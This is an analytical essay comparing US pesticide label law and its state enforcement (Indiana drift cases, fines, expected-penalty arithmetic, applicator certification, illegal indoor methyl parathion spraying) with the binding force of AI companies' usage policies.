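# What Pesticide Labeling Law Suggests About Enforceable AI Usage Policies

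## How a pesticide label binds its user, and what an AI usage policy is

In the United States, the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) makes it unlawful to use a registered pesticide in a way that its label does not allow. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approves the label's text, and state agencies do most of the enforcing. An artificial intelligence (AI) company's usage policy, or acceptable-use policy, similarly lists what people may not do with its models, but no US agency approves that list, and its force comes mostly from contract.

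A farmer who sprays soybeans with the weedkiller dicamba in a 14-mile-an-hour wind violates the label, and so breaks federal law, even if none of the spray reaches the neighbor's field. The dicamba labels that EPA approved in February 2026 allow spraying only in wind between 3 and 10 miles an hour (Hockenberry, Coppess and Endres, 2026, *Pesticide Problems, Part 2*). Under FIFRA, the federal pesticide law, a farmer normally gets a written warning first. A later offense can bring a civil penalty, and a knowing violation is a misdemeanor that carries up to 30 days in jail.

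Suppose someone asks a chatbot for two hundred fake restaurant reviews, which the developer's policy forbids. The developer can cap the user's queries or close the account. It may also have a claim for breach of contract, if such terms hold up in court. No official can fine the user just for violating the policy. If the reviews break a consumer-protection law, the user is liable, as he would be if he had written them himself.

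### How EPA approves a label

With narrow exceptions, nobody may sell a pesticide in the United States until EPA has registered it. The U.S. Congress' *Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act*, as consolidated in 2008, requires an applicant to file the complete formula, every claim it will make for the product, the directions for use and a full copy of the proposed labeling. On request, the applicant must also describe its tests and their results, or cite data that EPA may already consider. EPA's *Introduction to Pesticide Labels* describes the requirement as "extensive scientific data" on health and environmental effects. The National Agricultural Law Center's *Pesticides* adds that, for pesticides used on food crops, the company must also supply methods for detecting residues and specify how much residue may remain.

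EPA then weighs risk against benefit. It must find, among other things, that the product will work without "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment", and FIFRA's definition of those effects takes into account "economic, social, and environmental costs and benefits". So EPA can register a chemical it knows is dangerous if the benefits justify the risk that remains after restrictions on use.

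Much of that calculation assumes a user who follows the directions. The clearest sign is the statute's definition of misbranding. A pesticide is misbranded, and no one may sell it, if its directions and warnings would not be adequate to protect health and the environment "if complied with". But EPA must also find that the pesticide will not generally cause unreasonable harm "when used in accordance with widespread and commonly recognized practice". On its face, that wording lets the agency consider what farmers actually do as well as what the label tells them to do.

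Once EPA has reached a view, it makes sure that the label turns that view into rules about who may use the product, where, how, how much and how often. Its reviewers check the draft label for clarity, accuracy, consistency with agency policy and enforceability, according to EPA's *Label Review Training*. Manufacturers control some parts of the label, but EPA regulates most of the content. The agency also sorts products into general use and restricted use. Only certified applicators, or people they supervise, may apply restricted-use products.

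The binding text can be longer than it looks. FIFRA distinguishes the "label", which is the material printed on or attached to the container, from the "labeling", which also includes anything that accompanies the product and most documents the label refers to. A farmer who reads only what is printed on the jug can miss binding rules in a booklet. Hockenberry and colleagues found that the labels in three recent dicamba registrations appear to be more than 30 or 40 pages each.

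### What counts as misuse

Section 12(a)(2)(G) of FIFRA (7 U.S.C. § 136j(a)(2)(G)) makes it unlawful for any person "to use any registered pesticide in a manner inconsistent with ...". This applies to a homeowner with a can of wasp spray as well as to a farm business.

Fisher, Winik and colleagues (1994) write in *A Practitioner's Guide to the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act* that misusing a pesticide is a civil violation even when the user did not mean to. They add that anyone who knowingly uses a pesticide may face criminal liability for misusing it, even without specifically intending to ignore the label. EPA may issue a warning instead of a penalty if the violation happened despite due care or did no significant harm.

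Section 2(ee) defines inconsistent use as use "in a manner not permitted by the labeling", so a use the label doesn't mention is forbidden unless one of six exceptions applies. An imaginary insecticide's label might allow up to one quart an acre on tomatoes, by ground sprayer, against aphids. A grower may apply less than a quart, or spray less often, unless the label specifically prohibits it. The grower may target whiteflies instead, as long as the crop is still tomatoes and EPA has not required the label to limit the product to the pests it names. The grower may also use another application method if the label neither prohibits it nor restricts the user to the methods it lists, and may mix the product with fertilizer if the label does not prohibit it. The fifth exception covers uses under an experimental permit, an emergency exemption or a state registration for additional uses. The sixth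 covers anything else that EPA determines to be consistent with the purposes of the Act.

Another sentence lets farmers and foresters use a more concentrated mix than the label directs, unless EPA has specifically ruled otherwise. Fisher and colleagues warn that this does not allow a larger total dose on the same ground, so the tomato grower still cannot apply two quarts. The grower also cannot spray the lettuce in the next row. The exceptions allow some departures from the label on pests and methods, but not on the site or the maximum dose, which most of the risk assessment concerns.

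### From honest labels to lawful use

Federal law did not bind farmers to pesticide labels before 1972. *Pesticide Problems, Part I* (Hockenberry, Coppess and Endres, 2026) traces the law back to the Insecticide Act of 1910, which dealt with purity. Farmers were buying insecticides too weak to kill anything, or strong enough to ruin the crop, and honest manufacturers disliked the competition. The first FIFRA, in 1947, set rules for sellers. It required them to register their products with the Department of Agriculture, and it treated a product as misbranded if it injured people who used it as directed and the label carried no warning. According to EPA's history of the statute, *Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA)*, the 1947 law "did not regulate pesticide use", so a buyer could ignore the warning without committing a federal offense.

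EPA, created in 1970, wanted to close that gap. Hockenberry and colleagues quote David Dominick, an assistant administrator, telling a Senate committee that labeling gave "no direct authority to impose regulation on the use of a pesticide" after the sale. Another EPA official thought labels were inadequate because people were unlikely to follow them. In October 1972 Congress rewrote the statute, creating the general and restricted classes and making it unlawful to use a pesticide in a way inconsistent with its label.

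Some witnesses doubted that this would work. Cynthia Wilson of the Audubon Society testified that many people did not bother to read labels or could not understand them. Charles Black, of Michigan's Department of Natural Resources, doubted that ordinary readers, or even senators and people with doctorates, could understand the fine print. The new offense gave people a reason to read the label but did not make the text easier to follow.

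Hockenberry and colleagues go further. They argue that for general use pesticides, little changed in 1972 except that the user could now be the offender, and they suspect that the design moved blame from manufacturers to farmers. They note that the president of the chemical industry's trade association also wanted control over use at the center of the law. This is fair evidence that the industry found the arrangement acceptable, but weaker evidence of a plan to shift blame, since EPA officials were asking for the same power for their own reasons.

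### What an AI usage policy is

The fullest survey of AI usage policies, *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024), collected the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024. A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. A usage policy restricts the kinds of content users may generate with the model and the fields in which they may use it. Developers make these restrictions binding by writing them into their terms of service or the model's copyright license.

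How much a developer can do about a breach depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on servers that the provider or a partner controls, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface. Every request passes through those servers, so the provider can look for violations, limit queries or shut an account. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run the model themselves. The license still applies to them, but the developer cannot see what they do with the model or shut off their access. Of Klyman's 30 developers, 12 released the weights of their main models.

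A pesticide manufacturer is in much the same position as an open-weight developer, because it cannot watch or stop the spraying once the product is sold. Dominick complained in the early 1970s that authority ended at the point of sale. That complaint applies closely to downloadable models but hardly at all to hosted ones.

Unlike chemical companies, AI developers can build some of the policy into the product. They train models to refuse certain requests and run filters over the output. Klyman calls the rules behind these measures model behavior policies and distinguishes them from usage policies, because they govern what the model does rather than what the user does.

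### Permitted uses and forbidden ends

The biggest difference between the two documents is that a pesticide label lists what the user may do, including the permitted crops, sites and maximum dose, whereas a usage policy mostly lists what the user may not do and leaves everything else open. Klyman counted 127 distinct prohibitions across the 30 policies. Anthropic's policy had 69 of them, and the policy of Writer, a smaller company, had 14. Twenty-six policies prohibited disinformation or misinformation, and 26 prohibited harassment or abuse. Only seven mentioned weapons, but Klyman counted only explicit mentions, and a general ban on illegal or harmful activity may well cover weapons in the other 23.

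Whether a document lists permitted or prohibited uses determines how it applies to cases nobody foresaw. If a pesticide label does not mention lettuce, spraying lettuce is unlawful until someone produces data and EPA approves the use. A usage policy may not mention some new kind of fraud, in which case the user can argue that the developer allowed it, and the developer has to rely on a general clause or rewrite the policy.

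Developers have a good reason for writing policies this way. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) separates models built for specific tasks from those "constructed without a specific task in mind". A model of the first type, such as a program that reads chest X-rays, could come with a label listing approved scanners, patient groups and purposes. A closed list for a general chatbot would either be far too long or ban most of what people find it useful for. Developers do publish model cards, which are closer to labels in content because they describe a model's intended uses and the uses outside its scope. But a model card, as Klyman points out, is not an enforceable contract. Of the two documents, the usage policy is the one that resembles a label in its binding force.

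A label also regulates how a pesticide is applied, whereas a usage policy mostly regulates what the AI is used for. An inspector can check wind speed, dose, crop and date against weather records, receipts and samples without asking what the farmer intended. Many prohibitions in a usage policy depend on the user's purpose. A letter asking an elderly man to call a number about his bank account may come from the bank's fraud department or from a thief, and the wording can be identical. A provider that sees the request and the reply may still be unable to tell whether the use violates the policy.

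Pesticide labels and usage policies also differ in who decides their content. EPA reviews a company's draft label against a statutory standard. Klyman found that AI developers alone decide what their usage policies prohibit and rarely disclose how they enforce them. Some also use their policies to keep out competitors, a purpose unrelated to safety.

### Whether to govern uses or models

Earlier writing on AI has drawn on pesticide law, but mostly on the stages before a pesticide is used. A 2020 blog post, *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?*, imagines developers of well-defined systems such as facial recognition registering and testing them much as chemical companies do. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) considers the permit that a company needs from EPA to test an unregistered pesticide as a possible model for governing AI systems that developers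 use internally before release. In *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024) scored US agencies on traits such as expertise and enforcement against powerful companies, and EPA ranked first as a source of case studies. But the ranking covers the whole agency, and the regulation listed beside it concerns air pollutants. A brief search found no published comparison between AI usage policies and the binding pesticide label, so comparing them here is analysis without an established precedent.

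The comparison bears on an older dispute over whether the law should control how people use AI or control the models themselves. A TIME article on lessons from the military supports controlling use, and proposes limiting risky systems to "only vetted and trained users". Vetting would keep out some bad actors, and training would help well-meaning people who misunderstand the tool, such as a lawyer who has ChatGPT prepare a legal brief. *The AI Driver's Licence* would require users of advanced systems to hold a license, and defends "focusing on the usage stage of the AI lifecycle" as a way to reduce misuse. The International Center for Law & Economics opposes controlling the models. It argues that "virtually any technological tool" has both good and harmful uses, so rules that single out a class of models for being "dual use" presume harm without showing any.

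Opponents reply that putting responsibility on users "will always, predictably, result in users sometimes doing Bad Things", as *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* puts it, although that essay accepts that preventing every harm is not always worth the cost. Tech Policy Press' *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* argues more bluntly that the "burden must remain on the companies" whose tools are so easy to misuse. Pearson (2026) would even shield end users from negligence claims, arguing that AI models are too complex and unpredictable for existing liability rules to work well. FIFRA does nearly the reverse, holding the user responsible even for an honest mistake. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) takes the agencies that approve aircraft, drugs and nuclear plants as its model, and would have developers make a safety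 case, a reasoned argument that a model is safe to release, before they start building it.

Controlling the model is also difficult. Carpenter (2024) doubts that a simple version of drug-style approval would suit advanced AI, partly because it is hard to define the regulated product and to observe who is making one. Pesticide registration avoids the first problem because the company files a complete formula, and selling a product with a different composition is an offense. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, so it is not obvious which version an approval would cover.

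Pesticide law regulates both the product and its use, so it does not belong to either side of this dispute. The misuse ban applies to chemicals that EPA has already examined and whose directions it has judged adequate. FIFRA also allows the government to seize a pesticide that causes unreasonable harm when people use it as directed. The United States lacks most of this kind of review for AI before release. Ramakrishnan describes the regulation of foundation models at that stage as "anemic" and expects ordinary tort law to be the main form of governance for now. An AI usage policy therefore usually restricts the use of a product whose risks only its developer has formally assessed.

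## State enforcement of pesticide labels: inspections, complaints and fines

State agencies, rather than EPA, investigate most pesticide misuse in the United States. In Indiana, the Office of Indiana State Chemist at Purdue University does this work and publishes its case files, which record each step from a neighbor's complaint to a fine.

### One complaint in Indiana

Case PS22-0150 in the Office of Indiana State Chemist's *A Summary of Cases* (2023) began on May 20, 2022, when a man in Newburgh, Indiana, reported that spraying on a neighboring farm field had injured his trees. An investigator visited four days later. He found two fields that the herbicide could have come from, one to the southwest and one to the southeast, and photographed trees and garden plants with yellow edges and curled leaves. He sent damaged leaves to Purdue's plant diagnostic laboratory. The office's residue laboratory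 received samples from both fields and the man's property, along with a control sample.

The same day, the investigator phoned the farmer, who said he had sprayed both fields with the same mixture on separate days. The investigator told him to expect a form asking for details.

The diagnostic laboratory reported first that the yellowing looked like injury from glufosinate or from a group of weedkillers that includes metribuzin, although the spots on the strawberry leaves could also have been a blight. The farmer's form, which arrived on June 9, listed three weedkillers sprayed on the southwestern field on April 28 between 1:00 and 2:30 p.m., in a 10-mile-an-hour wind from the south. On July 1 the residue laboratory reported two of their active ingredients, metribuzin and metolachlor, on the neighbor's plants. In November the investigator compared the farmer's wind figure with readings from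 Evansville's airport, which showed winds of 5 to 10 miles an hour from the south and east, toward the neighbor.

On November 18, six months after the complaint, the office found that the farmer had not followed the label's directions on drift, the movement of a pesticide off the treated field. It fined him $1,000. One of the products was a restricted-use pesticide, it had done harm, and this was his second similar violation.

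Nobody had watched him spray, so the office built its case from leaves, a laboratory test, an airport's weather record and the farmer's paperwork. The case was easier than usual because one man had sprayed both suspect fields. When the evidence conflicts, officials tend to trust the instruments. Pennsylvania officials told a 2026 regional meeting of state pesticide officials that they sided with the weather data when a complainant's account did not match it, according to SFIREG's *2026 Spring Region 3 State Report* (2026).

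Another complaint from the same spring took far longer. A landowner in La Porte reported in June 2022 that spraying on the next field had injured his hardwood forest. Wind records showed sustained speeds above 20 miles an hour during the spraying. Residues on his trees were at least 1 percent of the level in the sprayed field, which the office treats as a sign of drift. But the case was still pending in April 2024, and the applicator's fine was $300, according to the Office of Indiana State Chemist's *A Summary of Cases* (2024).

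### State primacy, and when EPA may step in

Indiana cited the Newburgh farmer under its own pesticide law, which also makes it an offense to ignore a label. States normally handle such cases under the federal system because they have primary enforcement responsibility, or primacy, for pesticide use violations, as EPA's *Federal Insecticide, Fungicide and Rodenticide Act State Primacy* explains. To hold primacy, a state must have adequate pesticide use laws and enforcement procedures, and it must report to EPA. As of September 2017, every state except Wyoming had primacy. Tribes cannot formally hold primacy, but EPA may treat a tribe as if it did when the tribe has an enforcement agreement with the agency and suitable powers of its own.

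EPA must first refer a possible significant violation to the state, under the U.S. Code's *Failure by the State to assure enforcement of State pesticide use regulations*. If the state has not begun appropriate enforcement within 30 days, EPA may act itself. It may also act in an emergency that the state is unwilling or unable to handle. If a state's whole program remains inadequate after EPA has given it time to improve, EPA can take back all or part of the state's primacy. States can also choose to refer cases to EPA.

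The 30-day rule is a weaker check than it sounds because, on its face, a state can meet the deadline by starting promptly, however long it takes to finish. Indiana opened the La Porte case within two days of the complaint and was still working on it almost two years later.

### Federal and state penalties

FIFRA's penalties depend heavily on who broke the law. Congress set the civil maximum at $5,000 per offense for manufacturers, dealers and commercial applicators, and at $1,000 for private applicators. Private applicators are mostly farmers treating their own land, and they normally get a warning first. The U.S. Code's *Penalties* caps fines for people who apply pesticides only as a service at $500 for a first offense and $1,000 after that.

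Inflation adjustments have raised all of these figures. The eCFR's *Statutory civil monetary penalties, as adjusted for inflation, and tables* lists maximum penalties of $24,885 for companies and commercial applicators and $3,650 for private applicators. Those who only provide a service face up to $2,353 for a first offense and $3,650 for later ones. The January 2025 amounts still apply because a government shutdown left the Bureau of Labor Statistics without the October 2025 price data needed for the yearly adjustment. Vought (2026), in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, told agencies to keep the 2025 levels.

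EPA can rarely charge the maximum fine at will. It must consider the size of the business, whether the fine would force it to close and how serious the violation was, and it must offer a hearing in the violator's home county.

For a knowing violation, a manufacturer can face a year in prison and a $50,000 fine, and a commercial applicator of restricted-use products can face a year in prison and a $25,000 fine. A farmer can face 30 days in jail and, under FIFRA's text, a fine of up to $1,000. The largest criminal penalty under the statute up to 2015 was the $4 million that the manufacturer Scotts Miracle-Gro paid after pleading guilty in 2012 to offenses that included treating its wild bird food with insecticides toxic to birds.

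State law sets the fines, and Indiana's used to be very small. In the cases listed in the Office of Indiana State Chemist's *A Summary of Cases* (2021), a farmer whose spray drifted often paid $100 and a business $250. The law then allowed up to $250 for a first offense, $500 for a second and $1,000 after that, according to Thiele's *Bill Would Change Fines For Misusing Pesticides, Including Dicamba*. Arkansas allows up to $25,000 per violation, a hundred times what an Indiana business typically paid. The gap between actual fines in the two states was probably smaller, since $25,000 is a maximum.

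Since July 2021, under the Indiana General Assembly's *SEA 227* (2021), Indiana has based fines on the severity of the violation rather than mainly on the number of past offenses. Under the current text, which FindLaw reproduces, a minor violation brings a warning first and then a fine of up to $250. The fine is up to $500 for misusing a general-use product and causing damage, or for misusing a restricted-use product without causing damage. Misusing a restricted-use product and causing damage brings a fine of $1,000, the amount the Newburgh farmer paid, which the state chemist may not reduce.

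Violators get 20 percent off the lower fines for cooperating, another 20 percent for taking steps to prevent a repeat and another 20 percent for compensating the victim. Many of the $500 fines in the 2024 cases therefore fell to $300 or $400, and several first offenders got only a warning. The law also limits a case to five counts of the same violation. Before the change, the pest-control company Orkin faced 44 counts of failing to supervise an uncertified worker, though the office cut the total fine from $5,500 to $1,100.

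Unless the office has evidence of wrongdoing by a licensed business, the fine must go to the employee who sprayed or to that employee's supervisor. So in one 2024 case, after weedkiller killed 8 to 12 rows of a neighbor's corn, the office cited the farm cooperative and fined its applicator $400. This is hard on the worker and gives the cooperative little reason to change the schedule he was working under.

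Fines can be small even when people are hospitalized. The EPA Office of Inspector General describes a food-processing plant where someone used an unregistered pesticide and also violated a label that prohibited spraying at food-handling sites. Hospital staff treated eighteen people, and four stayed overnight. The violators agreed to pay the state $10,000.

### Inspections, and what EPA learns from them

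Even without a complaint, inspectors watch applications, visit farms and stores, and check the sales records of dealers who handle restricted-use pesticides. One such records check in September 2022 identified a farm that had bought these pesticides from Nutrien, a farm supplier, without a valid license. Nutrien had entered the wrong expiration date in its computer. Indiana fined Nutrien $5,000 and the farmer $2,000.

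EPA's compliance program gives states about $19.2 million a year toward this work, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Can Better Manage State Pesticide Cooperative Agreements* (2018). In return, each state commits to a set number of inspections of each type.

The national number of inspections is hard to establish. EPA's online dashboard, described in its *Analyze Trends*, has only two views, one for farms that employ workers and pesticide handlers and one for establishments that make and sell pesticides. Neither counts inspections of ordinary spraying by farmers who work alone. A search found no national table newer than 2012, and the 2012 table covers only the Worker Protection Standard, which sets rules on matters such as safety training, protective equipment and keeping workers out of treated fields.

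EPA's *National WPS Inspection and Enforcement Accomplishment Report 2012* (2013) lists 3,552 inspections, 287 warnings and 81 cases that ended in fines, or about one fine for every 44 inspections. Fewer than 300 of the inspections followed a complaint or tip. Florida inspected 808 times and fined one violator, while New Jersey inspected 181 times and fined 18. Florida also issued 40 warnings and took 73 other actions, so its officials were not ignoring violations, but a farm with the same violation was much more likely to be fined in New Jersey. The totals are incomplete because they cover only what states and tribes reported.

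The EPA Office of Inspector General has twice examined whether EPA knows what state pesticide enforcement achieves. For *EPA's Oversight of State Pesticide Inspections Needs Improvement* (2015), auditors compared 55 inspection files from six states with the notes of the EPA regional offices that had reviewed them. The regions did not consistently record the problems they found, and they often let the state choose which files to show them. Three of the four regions gave states no formal feedback, or none that they documented.

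The 2018 audit concluded that EPA could not ensure that its grants reduced the risks of misuse. The agency often approved state plans that included few inspections compared with the number the state had completed the year before. Funding per planned inspection varied widely between states, and EPA staff did not consistently check whether the amounts were reasonable. They also did not use one year's results to improve the next year's plan. EPA agreed with the recommendations in both reports and had carried out those from 2015 by July 2017.

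Later federal guidance and state statistics do not show whether misuse fell. The EPA's *Amended FY 2022-2025 FIFRA Cooperative Agreement Guidance* (2025) has appendices on overseeing states, setting enforcement priorities and reviewing funding applications, so the procedures exist at least on paper. The Oregon Department of Agriculture's *Pesticides Program 2025 Annual Report* (2025) attributes a fall in enforcement actions to a smaller backlog and to education and outreach. An effect from education and outreach would suggest that farmers were complying better, but a smaller backlog concerns only the department's workload, and the number of actions cannot separate the two.

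### Unreported damage and untraceable vapor

Complaints are no better as a measure of misuse, because most damage goes unreported. An Indiana official has estimated that about one case in ten gets reported, and EPA has put the figure at one in 25, though both are rough estimates. KPBS's *Pesticide Police, Overwhelmed By Dicamba Complaints, Ask EPA For Help*, a 2020 NPR report on state inspectors, also cites a survey in which 80 percent of Missouri farmers had stopped filing formal complaints, largely because they thought it did no good. Missouri's complaints had fallen by then, and a state official credited much of the drop to EPA's new restrictions, but some of it was probably due to farmers giving up on complaining.

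Complaints can overwhelm a state's inspectors. After farmers began spraying dicamba on growing soybeans, Indiana's pesticide complaints rose from about 60 a year to 200, and its inspectors no longer had time for routine visits to schools, golf courses and businesses. In Missouri, seven of the eight inspectors left within a year and a half. Losing routine visits affects enforcement well beyond dicamba, because those visits can catch violations before they harm anyone.

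The inspector then has to find out who was responsible. Droplets blown off a field during spraying usually leave heavier residues near the edge where they came in. Vapor is much harder to trace, because some products evaporate from the treated field hours or days later, when the wind may have changed, and can damage a whole neighboring field evenly. Andy Roth, an Indiana investigator, often saw soybean fields like this and could not tell NPR's reporter which direction the vapor had come from.

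Pesticide drift is still hard to trace to its source. In IPM Newsroom's *Pesticides can drift for miles, injuring plants. That can hurt farmers' bottom-line* (2026), Aaron Hager, a weed scientist at the University of Illinois, says that a neighboring field is sometimes the obvious source, but that inspectors can't look at every field when the spraying was five fields away. John Williams, who manages a vegetable farm in Urbana, has complained to the state for years. He says the state can hold only neighbors accountable, and his nearest neighboring farm is half a mile away. He has also begun to wonder about weedkillers on lawns and golf courses.

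In two of the cases that Indiana published in 2021, the office confirmed that dicamba had moved onto a neighbor's property but could not clearly identify the source. It also could not tell whether the cause was drift, later evaporation or spraying during an inversion, when a layer of warm air traps fine droplets near the ground. It still imposed fines. One applicator had sprayed while the wind blew toward a sensitive crop, and he and his employer paid $250. The other had used dicamba without being fully certified and paid $100. The office could prove those offenses from records without proving who had caused the damage.

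Such rules are much easier to enforce than a general order not to harm the neighbors. The company that hosts an AI model has the opposite problem from Roth's. It knows which account sent a request, but it may never learn whether the answer hurt anyone.

### The expected penalty for spraying on a forbidden day

A rough calculation shows how weak fines can be when most damage goes unreported. For a farmer deciding whether to spray on a day the label rules out:

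expected penalty = chance of a report × chance that the state traces the source and fines him × size of the fine

Suppose an Indiana farmer sprays a restricted-use weedkiller on 100 acres of soybeans while the wind is blowing toward a neighbor's sensitive crop, and damages it. By the Indiana official's estimate, there is a one-in-ten chance that the damage is reported, and state law sets the fine at $1,000. No rate is published for how often the state then traces the source and imposes a fine, so the one-half used here is an assumption, and probably too high for vapor damage. The expected penalty is 0.10 × 0.50 × $1,000, or $50.

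His gain is also an assumption. If waiting a week for a legal day would let the weeds grow and reduce his yield by one bushel an acre, and soybeans sell for $10 a bushel, spraying now is worth $1,000 to him, twenty times the expected penalty. If the gain were only $1 an acre, he would still come out $50 ahead.

The same sums for other fines, with the one-half assumption throughout, look like this:

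| Fine | Expected penalty if 1 case in 10 gets reported | Expected penalty if 1 in 25 gets reported |
|---|---|---|
| $100, typical for an Indiana farmer before July 2021 | $5 | $2 |
| $1,000, Indiana now, restricted-use product with damage | $50 | $20 |
| $3,650, federal maximum for a private applicator | $183 | $73 |
| $25,000, Arkansas maximum | $1,250 | $500 |

Only the Arkansas maximum fine produces an expected penalty above the assumed $1,000 gain, and only on the more optimistic estimate of reporting. A fine would have to reach $20,000 to offset that gain if one case in ten is reported, or $50,000 if one in 25 is. Even if Indiana traced and fined the source in every reported case, the expected penalty would be only $100.

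The calculation also makes state enforcement look stronger than it is, because it starts from spraying that did damage. If the farmer sprays on a forbidden day and the neighbor's crop is unharmed, nobody has much reason to complain, and the farmer can conclude that the rule was needlessly strict.

Some businesses seem to treat fines as a running cost. In two Indiana cases from 2021, a company that sprays roadsides let its product reach farmers' crops. The state office noted that this was the company's sixth similar violation and fined it $1,000 in each case.

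### Suspensions, lawsuits and voluntary compliance

Indiana can suspend a farmer's permit to use restricted pesticides as well as issue fines. In the cases it published in 2023, it suspended at least three farmers' permits for the growing season, April through September. One farmer was on his fifth similar violation. Another had skipped the required dicamba training, used the wrong additives and left no buffer between the spray and a neighbor's field, among other failures. The third had helped someone without a license to spray.

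A farmer without a permit has to hire someone else to apply restricted products. If that costs him an extra $8 an acre for each of two applications on 1,000 acres, the suspension costs him $16,000. These numbers are also assumptions, but they suggest that losing a permit can cost far more than the accompanying fine. With the same 5 percent chance of being reported and caught, the expected cost would be $800. Indiana seems to keep suspensions for repeated or multiple violations, though, so a first offender has less to fear.

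Revoking a business's license can get a penalty paid quickly. After Moxie Pest Control left a $6,500 penalty unpaid, the state sent the debt to collections, then revoked the company's license and its applicator's certification. Moxie paid on January 17, 2023, and the state immediately reinstated both.

A neighbor's lawsuit can cost a violator more than a state fine. Lewis Flohr, an Indiana farmer, told NPR that dicamba had cut the harvest on an 80-acre field by a third. Assuming 50 bushels an acre and $10 a bushel, he would have lost about $13,000, many times Indiana's largest fine for a single violation. He had begun warning his neighbors that he had a lawyer. The state's laboratory results and wind data could help in such a suit, and the discount for compensating a victim gives the violator some reason to settle. But a neighbor who sues has the same difficulty as the inspector in showing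 whose spray it was.

The calculation also assumes that farmers obey only when disobeying would cost them more, which isn't true of many farmers. Spray that drifts next door wastes money, and most people don't want to ruin the crops of neighbors they will see for decades. Kim Erndt-Pitcher of Prairie Rivers Network, an Illinois environmental group, doubts that any rules could make dicamba safe, but she says many applicators have sworn to her that they use it responsibly, and she thinks they "probably are following the law".

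The 2012 worker-protection figures fit that view. About four in five inspections, or more if some led to several actions, ended without a warning, fine, referral or other action. An inspector sees a farm on only one day, and some farms may have behaved better because he was there. But farms could not have expected inspections often, and most seem to have had their paperwork, warning signs and safety equipment in reasonable order.

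## Certified applicators, and two cases of restricted pesticides used in homes

The permits that Indiana suspends are part of a national system that controls who may buy and spray the most dangerous pesticides. Unlike fines, which follow a misuse, certification is required before purchase and is meant to keep these products away from anyone who has not met a standard of competence. Restricted pesticides were still used in homes in two well-documented cases, in one by self-employed sprayers with no license to treat homes and in the other by a professional firm with a trained and certified manager.

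### Which pesticides are restricted, and who may buy them

EPA restricts a pesticide if it could cause unreasonable harm to people or the environment without extra controls on its use. In practice, restricted products are the most acutely toxic ones and those that need special care, according to EPA's *Certification Standards for Pesticide Applicators*. The general public cannot buy them. Restriction keeps a dangerous product on the market on the assumption that trained people will handle it properly.

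A private applicator's certificate covers crops on land he owns or rents, or on someone else's land as part of a barter. Anyone else certified to use restricted products, such as the manager of a pest-control firm, is a commercial applicator.

States do most of the certifying, under plans that EPA approves. The U.S. Code's *Use of restricted use pesticides; applicators* requires a state to name a responsible agency and give assurances that it will have the legal authority, qualified staff and money. Commercial applicators must pass written exams. FIFRA does not let EPA require an exam for private applicators, though a state may, so some farmers can qualify through approved training alone. Both kinds of applicator must be able to understand a label. EPA (2020) told states that they could reasonably ask applicants to show this in English, because most restricted products have labels only in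 English.

EPA estimates that about one million certified applicators and 930,000 uncertified ones apply restricted pesticides. The uncertified applicators, nearly half of the total, must work under a certified applicator's direct supervision.

Dealers may sell a restricted product only to a certified applicator, or to someone buying it for a certified applicator to use, and they must keep records of their sales. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General, state inspectors check those records and also visit applicators to see whether their certificates are valid, their records are complete, and they spray only in the categories their certificates cover. The dealer's records cover only the sale, and the main evidence of where the product went afterward is the applicator's own record.

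### The 2017 rule

EPA tightened the standards in January 2017. The revised rule requires more competence from applicators and separate certifications for fumigation and for spraying from aircraft. It sets a minimum age of 18, with an exception for 16-year-olds who work under a close relative on a family farm. Uncertified workers must be trained in a manner they can understand before they apply a restricted product, and their supervisor must check the training records. Certification now lasts at most five years, whereas according to EPA there was no federal limit before the revision.

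States have been slow to put this into effect. They had until March 2020 to submit revised plans, and EPA later extended the deadline for approving them to November 2023, citing the pandemic and the difficulty of the work. By late October 2023 it had approved 67 of 68 plans. In December 2025, almost nine years after EPA issued the rule, its pesticide director reported that it had approved plans for all 50 states, five territories and five tribes, but that all of them were continuing under their old programs until the new plans were fully in place. Messina (2025), in *State and Regional Meetings*, expected full implementation to take several more years.

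States can also change their plans. According to *Applicator Certification Updates* (Schroeder, 2024), a state needs EPA's approval before it adds or drops a route to certification or delays full implementation by a year or more. It can change the passing grade on its exam and tell EPA afterwards. EPA was still collecting comments on the draft guidance in December 2025.

### Methyl parathion, sprayed indoors against cockroaches

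Methyl parathion is an insecticide for cotton, corn, rice and other field crops, and it attacks the nervous systems of both insects and humans. EPA has restricted it since 1978. Its registration allowed use only on certain crops in open fields, according to EPA's *Illegal Indoor Use of Methyl Parathion* (1997), and the containers carried a skull and crossbones. The chemical breaks down quickly outdoors but lasts indoors, and EPA found homes still too contaminated to live in three years after spraying.

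This persistence made the product attractive to people with cockroaches, since one cheap treatment kept killing for months. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Roach Men’ Left Toxic Trail*, published in October 1997, describes Paul Walls, a retired shipyard worker who sprayed hundreds of homes and businesses around Pascagoula, Mississippi. One customer paid him $45 for spraying twice a year, while commercial exterminators charged hundreds. Other men did similar work in New Orleans, Memphis, Chicago and Ohio, some for as long as a decade.

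The sprayers got the chemical from farm suppliers. Walls's partner, Dock Eatmon, found it at a feed store in Grand Bay, Alabama, and Walls and his wife went back repeatedly. Officials said the sprayers lied to get licenses for farm pesticides and rarely bought from the same dealer, to avoid suspicion. Walls's lawyer blamed the dealers, who he said "never asked questions".

In at least one case, the dealer had no legal reason to refuse the sale. EPA found that a Mississippi sprayer held a valid private applicator's card, which let him buy methyl parathion but use it only on crops. He broke the law when he sprayed it indoors, where neither the dealer nor the state was likely to see him.

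Getting a card was not hard, either. Eatmon, who said he had trouble reading and writing, told CNN that Mississippi had licensed him without a test. When the reporter asked how officials knew he was competent, he answered, "I don't know. It never came up," according to PCT's *CNN Investigates Unlicensed Pesticide Applicators*. Walls, who is partly deaf, said he had not heard much of the required class. Both men had reason to play down what they knew, and at Eatmon's trial prosecutors called members of his church, who testified that he read and discussed the Bible with ease.

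The pest-control industry's trade association asked reporters to call these men unlicensed. That was fair for their work in homes, but some held a license to buy farm chemicals.

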